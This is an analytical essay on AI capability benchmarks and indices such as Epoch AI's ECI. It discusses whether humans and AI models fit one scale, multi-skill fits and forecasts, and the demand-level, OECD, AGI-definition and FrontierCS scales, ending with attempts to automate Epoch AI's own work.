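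Employment is a poor test of the Lab's narrower claim, since people keep jobs for many reasons unrelated to answering exam questions. But the reader is right about the names, because "Average Human" sounds like a description of a person, while the score of 0.55 comes from two or three written tests. The Lab's defence is strongest for GPQA Diamond, where two groups of experts answered the questions and today's best AI models beat both. It doesn't apply to the expert result on MMLU, which is an estimate, or to the one on PRBench Finance, which is a rate of agreement.

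## Can people and AI models be placed on a single line?

The equation behind the index gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope, whoever takes the test. Including groups of people in the fit therefore assumes, at least, that tasks have the same order of difficulty for people as for AI models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) notes that the ECI reflects how difficult tasks are for AI models on average, not for people.

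Specialists in testing call the required property measurement invariance. A test has it if two people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. A question that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning. For example, an arithmetic problem about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game than for equally able pupils who play it. A group that does worse on every question may be weaker, but the rule fails when the gap between equally able members of two groups changes from question to question.

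A single line can fail to represent the results of just two test-takers on two benchmarks. In the example below, the person's results are close to real ones for highly educated non-specialists, and the AI model is invented.

| Test-taker | Visual puzzles | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 98% | 22% |
| AI model | 30% | 75% |

As long as slopes are positive, a higher capability means a higher expected result on every benchmark. But the person scores higher than the AI model on the puzzles and lower on the science questions, so no pair of capabilities can reproduce both columns, whatever the difficulties and slopes.

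Least squares still produces an answer. It can match the puzzle results exactly and make the science benchmark's slope almost zero, so that both test-takers have an expected science result of 48.5%. Each science prediction is then off by 26.5 points. Matching the science results instead leaves larger errors of 34 points on the puzzles, so least squares chooses the first fit, which ranks the person higher. But the ranking depends on which benchmarks are included. Adding a second science benchmark with the same results reverses it, because the science errors then count twice.

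Similar kinds of people can land far apart on the ECI scale, depending on the benchmark. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a score of 98% on ARC-AGI for science and engineering graduates, which corresponds to an ECI of about 164. PhDs tested outside their own field scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, which corresponds to about 116. The difference of 48 points is twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. An AI model with an ECI of 116 would be expected to score only 0.2% on ARC-AGI.

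Test-makers often drop questions that show differential item functioning, and the Lab did much the same in March 2026 when it removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people. The remaining benchmarks were mainly technical and scientific, so the scale then measured performance on such tests.

### Differences among AI models

AI models fit on a single line much better, but not perfectly. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical order. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. An AI model that ranks high in one subject therefore usually ranks high in others.

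Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what a single score leaves out. It used principal component analysis, which combines benchmark results into weighted sums, called components, chosen so that a few of them account for as much of the variation as possible. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it looks like a measure of general capability.

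The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tasks such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company, and negative weights to video questions, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the author's recognised the pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models. The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

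The figure of half the variation may be an overestimate. Many results were missing, and the analysis filled each gap using the five nearest neighbours in the data, which probably makes the results look more regular than they are.

The two reference points of the ECI scale are the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the five most Claude-like AI models, and GPT-5, which was among the five least. The 20 points between them therefore reflect a different mix of strengths as well as a gain in general capability. The gap is probably smaller than 20 points on computer tasks and larger on hard mathematics.

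Separate scores for each subject show such profiles. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each AI model's capability using only its results in one subject. An AI model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical AI model with a general score of 160. To calculate a subject score, Epoch AI requires results between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that subject.

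In Lee's September comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index but trailed it by three on software, 164 to 167. This is the same kind of conflict as the one between the person and the AI model, but smaller. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope of 0.08, three points change the expected result by at most six percentage points. A single line can put leading AI models with similar scores in the wrong order, but it doesn't misplace any of them by 48 points.

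The subject scores can't show whether AI models have improved faster in mathematics than in software, because Epoch AI rescales each subject so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as they do on the general index. This makes every subject rise at about the same pace as the general index, and it hides any difference between those two models' subject profiles. The scores can still show changes within one family of AI models. In most generations, Claude models have done better in software than their general scores predict, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 narrowed the family's deficit in mathematics to less than a point.

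Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why one component captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores, and both would produce similar scores. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once.

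The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not also make its AI models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would check whether general capability predicts results on an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. But it is hard to know which tasks are unusual without knowing what the AI models were trained on.

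### How many skills do benchmarks reveal?

The number of skills an analysis finds depends partly on the tests it uses. The Lab cites four earlier studies, led by Burnell, Maia Polo, Kipnis and Ruan, that found a small number of underlying skills, such as reasoning, language modelling and following instructions.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, analyzed the results of 100 AI models on more than 34,000 individual questions from 16 benchmarks, six meant to measure reasoning and ten meant to measure safety. The analysis found two dimensions, general reasoning and safety, without any information about how the benchmarks were grouped. Benchmarks did not always measure what their labels suggested. Results on BBQ, a test of social bias usually grouped with safety, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety, perhaps because its questions require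 careful reading.

BenchMIRT predicted whether an AI model would get a hidden question right, and it was correct 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that assumes the model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. However, the plain average was slightly better at ranking AI models on randomly hidden questions. Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could reveal other dimensions, and a collection that is mostly about safety would almost certainly produce a safety dimension. The AI models in the study all date from March 2025 or earlier.

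### A fit with four skills

The Lab's follow-up study of September 2026 gives people and AI models four scores each instead of one. It enters nine human tiers, including committees and two groups of high-school students, and uses a Bayesian method like the one that Epoch AI later adopted for the ECI. The expected result on a benchmark is

expected result = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

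Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's four skills. The loadings a₁ to a₄ are positive weights for how much each skill counts on the benchmark, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The result expected from guessing is g, such as 0.25 for questions with four options. When the weighted skills add up to d, the expected result is halfway between g and 1.

This equation resolves the conflict in the example because the puzzles can depend on one skill and the science questions on another, and the person can be strong in the first skill and weak in the second.

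Strengths can also make up for weaknesses. On a benchmark that depends equally on two skills, a test-taker with skill levels of 2 and −1 does as well as one with 0.5 and 0.5. The Lab tried an alternative in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge. A mixture of the two approaches converged only under heavy constraints and predicted less well.

Four skills need more data than one, and the Lab had less for each test-taker. Only 6% of the cells in its table were filled, compared with about a fifth in the original fit. The average test-taker had about six results, from which the fit had to estimate four skills. Many combinations of skills and loadings explained the results equally well, so the Lab added two assumptions:

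- **Human ordering.** A Domain Expert is at least as good as a Skilled Generalist on every skill, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The fit can't break this rule, but the rule does not say how large the gaps are. It also leaves some tiers unranked, such as Top Performers and committees of experts.
- **AI model families.** Each new release in a family, such as Claude Opus, probably improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed. The data can override this expectation.

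The Lab tested each version by hiding results one at a time and adding up the log probabilities the fit gave them. The table shows how far each version's total fell below the final version's.

| Fit | Different sets of skills found | Shortfall in predictive score |
|---|---|---|
| One skill | 1 | 1,000 |
| Three skills, both assumptions | 2 | 191 |
| Four skills, human ordering only | 2 | 109 |
| Four skills, neither assumption | 2 | 107 |
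| Four skills, both assumptions | 1 | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from allowing more than one skill. The human ordering alone did not measurably improve predictions, since the difference between 109 and 107 is far smaller than the margin of error of about 18. The rule may well be true, but these predictions are not evidence for it. The Lab's list has only 52 human results, too few to test the rule on each of four skills.

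### Where people and AI models stand

The Lab named each skill after the benchmarks that depend on it most and on the other skills least.

| Skill | Defining benchmarks | Leading AI models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI, VPCT | Probably above Average Humans, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human tier |
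| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with Skilled Generalists |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar older tests | Not measured |

The result for science is based on the most data. On the chemistry part of WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, PhD-level chemists scored 43.3% and the best AI model scored 80.9%. In biology the scores were 60.5% and 87.5%, and on GPQA Diamond they were 81.2% and 94.6%. The Lab gives a probability of 0.85 to 0.95 that AI models have passed each human tier.

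But the fit also puts every AI model since 2023 above the human tiers on this skill. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored far below the experts on GPQA Diamond, so its high position must come from other tests. The Lab attributes this to the benchmarks, which measure recall across a whole field more than the ability to do science. Someone can have that ability without the recall, as when a chemist runs a laboratory despite having forgotten most of the toxicology in a textbook.

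The human results on the three benchmarks that define Fluid Intelligence come from average people and from science and engineering graduates. No Domain Expert or Top Performer took any of them. The experts' lead over AI models therefore depends largely on the rule that experts are at least as good as generalists, and the size of that lead is mostly a guess.

There is even less evidence about Agentic Capabilities, the ability to work through long tasks rather than answer questions. None of its three defining benchmarks has a human result in the Lab's list. The closest human result is from OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, on which computer science students scored 72.4%.

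People come out ahead on Legacy QA, but this isn't evidence of how they compare with current AI models. The eight benchmarks that define this skill most clearly were last used on AI models from mid-2024 or earlier, many of which already scored around 90%. Developers have since moved on to harder tests, so the fit estimates recent models' scores on this skill from its prior assumptions, not from test results. The Lab therefore left Legacy QA out of its forecasts.

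### The forecasts and the four dissenting runs

To forecast, the Lab took many plausible sets of skills from the fit, found the record-setting AI models in each, and extended the record at its pace over an 18-month window. If that pace continues, AI models will match Domain Experts on Fluid Intelligence in spring 2027 and overtake Top Performers around mid-2028, and they will overtake the committee of experts on Agentic Capabilities by mid-2027.

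These dates come from only six of the ten runs of the calculation. Each run explores combinations of skills and loadings that fit the data. The other four runs produced the same four skills and described the results equally well, but they placed the human tiers differently. Averaged over the nine tiers, people were 2.71 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 0.71 units higher on Fluid Intelligence in those four runs than in the six.

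| Skill | Six runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | AI models have probably passed Average Humans | AI models are still below Average Humans |
| Agentic Capabilities | AI models pass the committee of experts by mid-2027 | AI models soon pass every human tier |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | AI models have passed every tier | Human tiers hardly move |

The table shows two readings of the same data, and the available results don't establish which is right. The six-to-four split between runs doesn't mean the first set of dates has a 60% chance of being right, because how many runs end in each solution depends partly on where they start, and a run that settles in one may never reach the other.

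The two groups of runs disagree most where there are the fewest human results. On science, where Domain Experts have about a dozen results, the tiers differ by only 0.04 units between the two groups. On Agentic Capabilities, having a few experts take SWE-Bench Pro would probably help settle the dates more than any change to the equation.

Even within the six runs, the 95% intervals for some dates extend to 2035. The Lab found that its fit tends to overstate uncertainty about individual benchmark results, but this doesn't help choose between the two solutions.

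GPT-6 Astra, released after the Lab finished its analysis, complicates the puzzle forecast. OpenAI reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series as the puzzles that define Fluid Intelligence. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026), the organisation behind the test recorded 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's system but 62.7% with its standard software.

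If ARC-AGI-3 were as steep as the first ARC-AGI, those two results from the same AI model would be 30 ECI points apart. The higher result suggests that the best AI models may reach the human tiers on puzzles well before the forecast dates. Neither result shows how the model compares with experts, who would have to take the same test for that comparison.

### Converting human tiers into hours

Time horizons and human tiers both anchor the single line, and they can be checked against each other. Ho and colleagues used only AI models to fit their formula for converting a capability score into a time horizon, exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58) minutes. If people and AI models shared a line, the formula should also give sensible times for the Lab's human tiers of March 2026.

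| Human tier | Raw score | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | 5 seconds |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | 3 minutes |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | 2 hours |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | 10 hours |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | 3,100 hours |

Two hours is hardly the task length at which the professionals METR timed fail half their attempts. The Domain Expert's two-hour figure may look plausible, but only because this tier scores close to GPT-5, whose measured time horizon is also about two hours.

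The figure for Average Humans is implausible. It implies that they fail half of all tasks that take a skilled person five seconds, yet crowd workers in this tier scored 88.4% on ScienceQA, where just reading a question can take longer than that. The Top Performer's figure of 3,100 hours is about a year and a half of full-time work, but neither of the two tests used to calculate the Top Performer's score involved a project of that length.

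Part of the problem is that the two fits use slightly different scales. Lowering every tier by 0.16, so that GPT-5 has the same score in both, shortens all the times by a factor of 1.8. The units may also differ in size, because Claude 3 Opus scores 1.67 in the original fit but just over 1.54 in the Lab's. A conversion that matches both AI models gives Average Humans about 15 seconds and Top Performers 400 to 500 hours. The times for Top Performers also depend on extending the formula far beyond GPT-5, the strongest AI model used to make it. Even with these corrections, 15 seconds is not a believable limit for an ordinary adult.

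The larger problem is that the formula describes how two abilities grew together in AI models. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, developers improved performance on both exam questions and long software tasks, so models with higher exam scores also had longer time horizons on software tasks. This correlation would appear in both Epoch AI's contingent world and its deep one.

People acquire these abilities differently. Someone who never studied physics may do badly on GPQA and still complete a day-long task such as repairing an engine or organising a wedding. If they also can't program, they would fail most of METR's software tasks, including short ones. A person's success on such a task depends heavily on whether they know the field, whereas in the formula it depends on the task's length.

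In the four-skill study's terms, the written tests mostly measure Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, while METR's tasks are closer to Agentic Capabilities. Measuring how the two are related in people would require people who have taken both kinds of test. METR could start by giving GPQA Diamond to the professionals it already times on its tasks.

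## Can a scale be built so that its levels already mean something?

Epoch AI built its scale first, and other researchers then looked for task lengths or groups of people to match it. The alternative is to define the levels before testing anyone. A swimming club using the first approach would time hundreds of swimmers, fit a score to the results and then try to work out what a score of 60 means. Using the second, it might define level 1 as floating without help and level 2 as swimming 25 metres without stopping. Anyone who hears "level 2" then knows what the swimmer can do, although the definitions don't show whether levels 1 and 2 are as far apart as levels 2 and 3.

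### How school tests describe a score

PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, starts with a fitted scale, much like the ECI. PISA's makers divide the scale into bands and describe each band by the questions that pupils in it can usually answer. In mathematics, Level 2 begins at about 420 points. A pupil at this level can, for example, compare the lengths of two routes or convert a price into another currency. Testing specialists call this method scale anchoring.

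The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) in the United States works in the opposite order. Its governing board first described what pupils should know to count as Basic, Proficient or Advanced. Panels of teachers and members of the public then helped choose the cut scores, the points on the scale where each label begins.

Such panels often use one of two methods. In the Angoff method, each panel member imagines a pupil who only just deserves the label and estimates that pupil's chance of answering each question correctly. If the estimates for five questions are 90%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 30%, they add up to a cut score of 3.1 marks out of 5. The panel then averages its members' cut scores.

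In the bookmark method, the panel gets a booklet of the questions, ordered from easiest to hardest. Each member places a bookmark where the borderline pupil would no longer have a good chance of answering correctly, and that place is converted into a score using the questions' fitted difficulties.

A "good chance" is often taken to mean two in three, but that threshold is a choice, and changing it moves every level. In the equation behind the ECI, the expected result on a benchmark reaches a chosen rate p at a score of difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p)) / slope. The table applies this formula to ARC-AGI, WeirdML and an invented benchmark.

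| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Score for 50% | Score for 67% | Score for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 145.4 | 148.7 | 152.0 |
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 145.4 | 154.1 | 162.7 |
| Invented | 150.5 | 0.21 | 150.5 | 153.8 | 157.1 |

GPT-5, with a score of 150, has "mastered" both ARC-AGI and WeirdML if mastery means 50%, only ARC-AGI if it means two thirds, and neither if it means 80%. The invented benchmark is harder than WeirdML at 50% but easier at 80%, so the order of the two in a panel's booklet could depend on the threshold. PISA places a question at the score where a pupil has a 62% chance of answering it correctly.

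Epoch AI could describe bands of the ECI in the same way, by listing questions that models scoring about 150 usually get right and questions they usually get wrong. But this requires results on individual questions, which are not public for many benchmarks. Epoch AI would also have to check the descriptions whenever a refit changed the scores.

### Levels based on how many people would succeed

In the ECI, a benchmark's difficulty depends on how AI models performed on it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each question by what it demands of whoever answers it. The paper introduces 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rubric describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, and gives three sample questions per level.

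For academic knowledge, levels 1 to 5 run from elementary school to graduate study. Another rubric, Volume, rates how long a competent person would need to complete a task, and its level 5 starts at 16 hours.

To make the rubrics comparable, the team tied their levels to the share of people who would succeed. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The team also gives a stricter definition, under which at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people should include somebody who answers a level l question correctly. At level 5, that means about one person in 33,000 can answer, so the two rules differ by about half a level.

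GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five members of the team checked a sample of 900, with three people rating each question and discussing large disagreements. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the group's consensus ratings was 0.86, on a measure where 0.7 is usually considered good. This shows that GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as their makers would, but it doesn't show that one person in 10,000 can answer a level-5 question.

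An AI model's score on a rubric is the level at which it should get half the questions right. The calculation uses only questions on which no other demand has a higher level. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences. Its plain accuracy on those questions was 62%, and Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the hardest ones 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but wouldn't change its score. Testing more AI models doesn't change the score either, whereas it can change any score on the ECI.

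The team also tested whether the ratings predict results left out of training. For each AI model, they trained a program to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's 18 ratings and how easy the question is to guess. For comparison, they trained another program on numerical summaries of each question's words and fine-tuned a language model on the questions' full text. The table shows how often each method gave a higher chance to a question the AI model got right than to one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

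| Prediction based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word summaries | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings helped most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a user most needs a prediction, but they worked less well for reasoning models. For o1, the value fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues partly blame a shortage of questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail.

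Microsoft's summary *ADeLe* reports that the method of the same name predicts how AI models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will perform on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure is close to the 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks in the 2025 results, but those values measure how well the method ranks questions, not how many of its predictions are correct.

### Are the levels really ten times rarer?

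The main objection to the demand scales comes from a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). It compared the ratings with people's results on five sets of tests, including PISA and TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. If the levels worked as intended, success would be ten times rarer at each higher level. The last column of the table shows how much rarer success would become over three levels if the measured factors held at each level.

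| Demand | Factor per level | Success at level 5 compared with level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | 10 | 1,000 times rarer |
| Volume | 32 | About 33,000 times rarer |
| Attention | 17 | About 4,900 times rarer |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 130 times rarer |
| Comprehension | About 1 | About equally common |

Level 5 in attention and level 5 in comprehension are therefore not equally rare among people. An AI model that scores the same on both rubrics may be far ahead of most people in one and ordinary in the other.

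These factors are uncertain too, because no test has a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate, from the results of the group that took it, how many people worldwide would answer each question correctly. To check this method, they had the models predict a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as younger participants.

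On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for the subgroup's unchanged results. On TIMSS, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unchanged results had a correlation of 0.83, so the language models made the ranking of questions worse. Going from a sample of schoolchildren to all of humanity is a much larger step than going from a subgroup to the full sample it came from.

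In *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab calls the worldwide estimates too fragile for now. It instead compared 21 AI models directly with the TIMSS results of pupils aged 13 to 14. By 2024, AI models had overtaken a pupil at about the top 20% mark in all seven skill groups it could compare. We can infer little about adults from this comparison, but it uses real results from large samples of pupils.

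The Lab also found that at least one AI model had passed level 5 in every group of skills. No question in the set has a rating above 5, so a score of 6 is extrapolated from how rarely a model fails on easier questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, which would leave the lower levels as they are. Somebody would still have to write questions for those levels and find out how many people can answer them.

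Treating the skills separately causes another error. In the Lab's example, a question demands level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences. An AI model that scores 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences will probably fail because of its weak natural science, but the calculation counts the failure against its formal science.

### Levels set by expert judgement

The OECD, the international organisation that runs PISA, took a simpler approach with its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. Small groups of specialists described five levels in each of nine domains, including language, creativity and handling objects, then judged which level current AI systems had reached.

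In language, a level-1 system matches keywords, as a simple search engine does. A level-3 system reliably understands and produces correct meanings and can do tasks such as scoring essays. A level-5 system handles style, tone and humour, learns any language from a small amount of data and keeps learning throughout its life. At publication, the specialists put the most advanced language models at about level 3.

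A reader needs no statistics to understand these descriptions, but each level combines several abilities that may develop separately. An AI model could write good jokes, a level-5 ability, without being able to learn anything after its release. The specialists ran into this difficulty with problem solving, where language models could take in problems stated in everyday language, a level-3 ability, but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle.

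Very different systems can get the same level on the scale for social interaction. The scale covers having a body, remembering past encounters and having a distinct identity, as well as four social skills. ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both got level 2. The chatbot had a strong social memory but no body, while the robot had a body but was worse at solving social problems.

The ADeLe Team, the group behind the demand scales, objects to the OECD having experts assign its levels instead of deriving them from test results, but accepts that this simpler approach can be useful to policymakers. The objection is strongest where tests are scarce. For problem solving, the experts listed five to ten AI benchmarks for each level, so another group could at least check the ratings. For creativity, they found no comprehensive benchmark, and few tests cover the full complexity of social interaction.

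The levels can also change. The OECD notes that a language task may shift to a different level when its organisers make it harder because AI has improved. It calls the indicators a beta version and expects to revise them with AI researchers and psychologists. A rating therefore needs a date and a version number, as an ECI score does.

### A percentage of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and an AI that scores 100% is an AGI.

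The table gives the scores from October 2025, with ten points available in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
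| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, such as a conversation with a user from the week before. A composite of ordinary benchmarks can miss this gap because few benchmarks test whether an AI model remembers anything from one day to the next.

The total depends heavily on weighting the ten domains equally. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would get 74% and GPT-4 would get 41%. Doubling the weight of memory storage, and shrinking the others to make room, would instead lower GPT-5 to 51%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

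Adding up the domain scores also lets strengths cancel out weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that scores 90% in total but has a kind of amnesia because it can't store memories. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead penalises uneven profiles by using geometric means, which multiply the scores and then take a root. GPT-4 scored full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80%, but its geometric mean is 6.3%.

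But a geometric mean is zero if any score in it is zero. The reported 6.3% implies that the calculation replaced the zero with 0.0001%. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 40%. The penalty for a missing ability therefore depends mostly on the small number used to replace the zero, which is unrelated to GPT-4.

The human standard for a score of 100% is mastery of every domain, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from merely having a college degree. The sample tasks include calculus and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, so many graduates would presumably score below 100%. Giving the tests to a representative group of graduates would show how far below. Without that result, 57% is only a share of the available marks and can't be read as a percentage of what a typical educated adult can do.

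Graders also have to judge many tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect totals to vary from grader to grader. They see an advantage in describing tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, because graders can use the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition current, but totals from different years may be based on different tests.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for building on established human tests and for naming the people AI has to match, but criticizes it for not stating whether an AI only has to show an ability when prompted. An AI model could pass every test on request and still be unable to pursue a goal without help.

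### Points for beating published code

The FrontierCS Capabilities Index compares AI models with work that people have already done, rather than with imagined adults or estimates of the world's population. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes computer science papers with public code and deletes the code containing each paper's contribution. An AI agent (an AI model with software that lets it use tools) then has five hours to write a replacement. The deleted code is the human reference.

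A run passes only if the new code beats the reference on every measure in every test case, including cases the agent has not seen. In one video generation task, the agent's code must run in at most 96% of the original time while keeping picture quality within narrow limits. Across 48 tasks, the best of 12 agents, which used Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of its runs. On 16 of the tasks, no agent passed.

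The index is a fit in the style of the ECI, but its inputs are comparisons with the reference. One input is which measures a run beat. The other is the margin between the run's overall score and the reference's, which shows how close a failed run came. The chance of beating a measure is

chance = σ((agent's index + luck of the run − difficulty) / 10)

An agent 20 points above a measure's difficulty has an 88% chance of beating it in an average run. If a task has three such measures, the chance of beating all three is 68%. Luck varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. In a run with 20 points of bad luck, the chance falls to 50% for each measure and 12.5% for all three. Each agent tried each task only once, which helps explain why the index can separate only agents that are far apart.

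The human reference has no score on this index because its code can't beat itself. If Mang and colleagues entered it as another agent, it would tie on every comparison. Ties add no margin, and the reference would fail every task that requires an improvement, such as a 4% saving in time. It would probably rank near the bottom, even though 11 of the 12 agents failed to beat it in most of their runs.

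The fit does contain a human mark for each task, the index at which an agent's expected score equals the reference's. But the 48 marks come from different teams, so their average would describe a combination of specialists, like the Domain Expert tier, not a typical computer scientist.

The agents and the original researchers also worked under different conditions. The agents had five hours, while the researchers had no such limit. But the agents started with a working project and a clear target, whereas the researchers had to come up with the idea and build the surrounding code. The agents may also have learned about some of the published methods in training.

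A pass therefore has a clear human meaning, but the index number does not. Zero on the index is the strength of the agent based on Kimi K2.7, so a score of 30 means 30 points above that agent. To interpret a score, a reader has to look up the difficulties of the tasks. A task's difficulty is the index at which an agent passes it half the time. The median task's difficulty is about equal to the strongest agent's index.

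### Who decides, and what can be checked

| Scale | Who decides what a level means | How to check it | What happens as AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scales | The authors of the rubrics, with GPT-4o as rater | Give the questions to representative groups of people | Levels stay, but the questions run out at level 5 |
| OECD indicators | Small groups of specialists | Ask other specialists, or use benchmarks where they exist | Specialists may revise the levels |
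| AGI definition | The authors, through the tasks and weights, and the graders | Repeat the grading and test educated adults | The total stops at 100%, and the tests may change |
| FrontierCS index | The researchers who wrote the original code and those who set the pass rules | Run the code again | The reference stays, but refits can move the scores |

Defining levels in advance still requires judgement, but moves it from the end of the process to the beginning, where readers can examine it. Readers can challenge the 10% weight for memory storage and the 4% saving in time because the researchers state both.

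The judgement is easiest to test when a definition leads to a measurable prediction. The demand scales implied that success would become ten times rarer with each level, but Romero and colleagues showed that for several demands it does not. Nobody could refute the equal weights in the AGI definition this way, because they reflect a view of what matters.

Fixed levels also don't guarantee a lasting scale. The FrontierCS reference code won't change, but if every agent beats it, the tasks will no longer distinguish between agents. Mang and colleagues hold more than 100 further tasks in reserve, but adding them would require a new fit. AI systems will probably take longer to reach the OECD's top level for social interaction, which requires deep emotional understanding in any setting. However, that level is so broad that two specialists could watch the same system and disagree about whether it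 had reached it.

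## Does a high score mean that an AI can do a job?

In February 2026, Anson Ho, first author of the Rosetta Stone paper, tried to get AI models to do three tasks from his job at Epoch AI. The models failed all three, as he describes in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026).

One task was to rebuild a web page that lets visitors run an economic simulation with over forty settings. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, produced a working page, but many of its forecasts differed widely from the original's. In another task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from data Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback totalling about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again. A third task was to copy a finished article onto two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main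 text onto one of them but made up the footnotes.

One person chose and judged these tasks, so the results could only give a rough impression. Epoch AI then built a larger test with fixed grading, the Epoch Automation Reports.

### Eleven tasks from Epoch AI's own work

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) published the results in October in *We tried to automate Epoch*. According to Mantell and Stewart, six AI models each tried 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and got about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

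Epoch AI graded the output with a rubric, a list of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. If an AI model met every requirement, Epoch AI could hand the task over to it. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. But if an employee had submitted the output, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for changes on every task.

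Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean AI models are 65% of the way to automating the work, partly because the models may be meeting the easier items. In research design, for example, the models suggested promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

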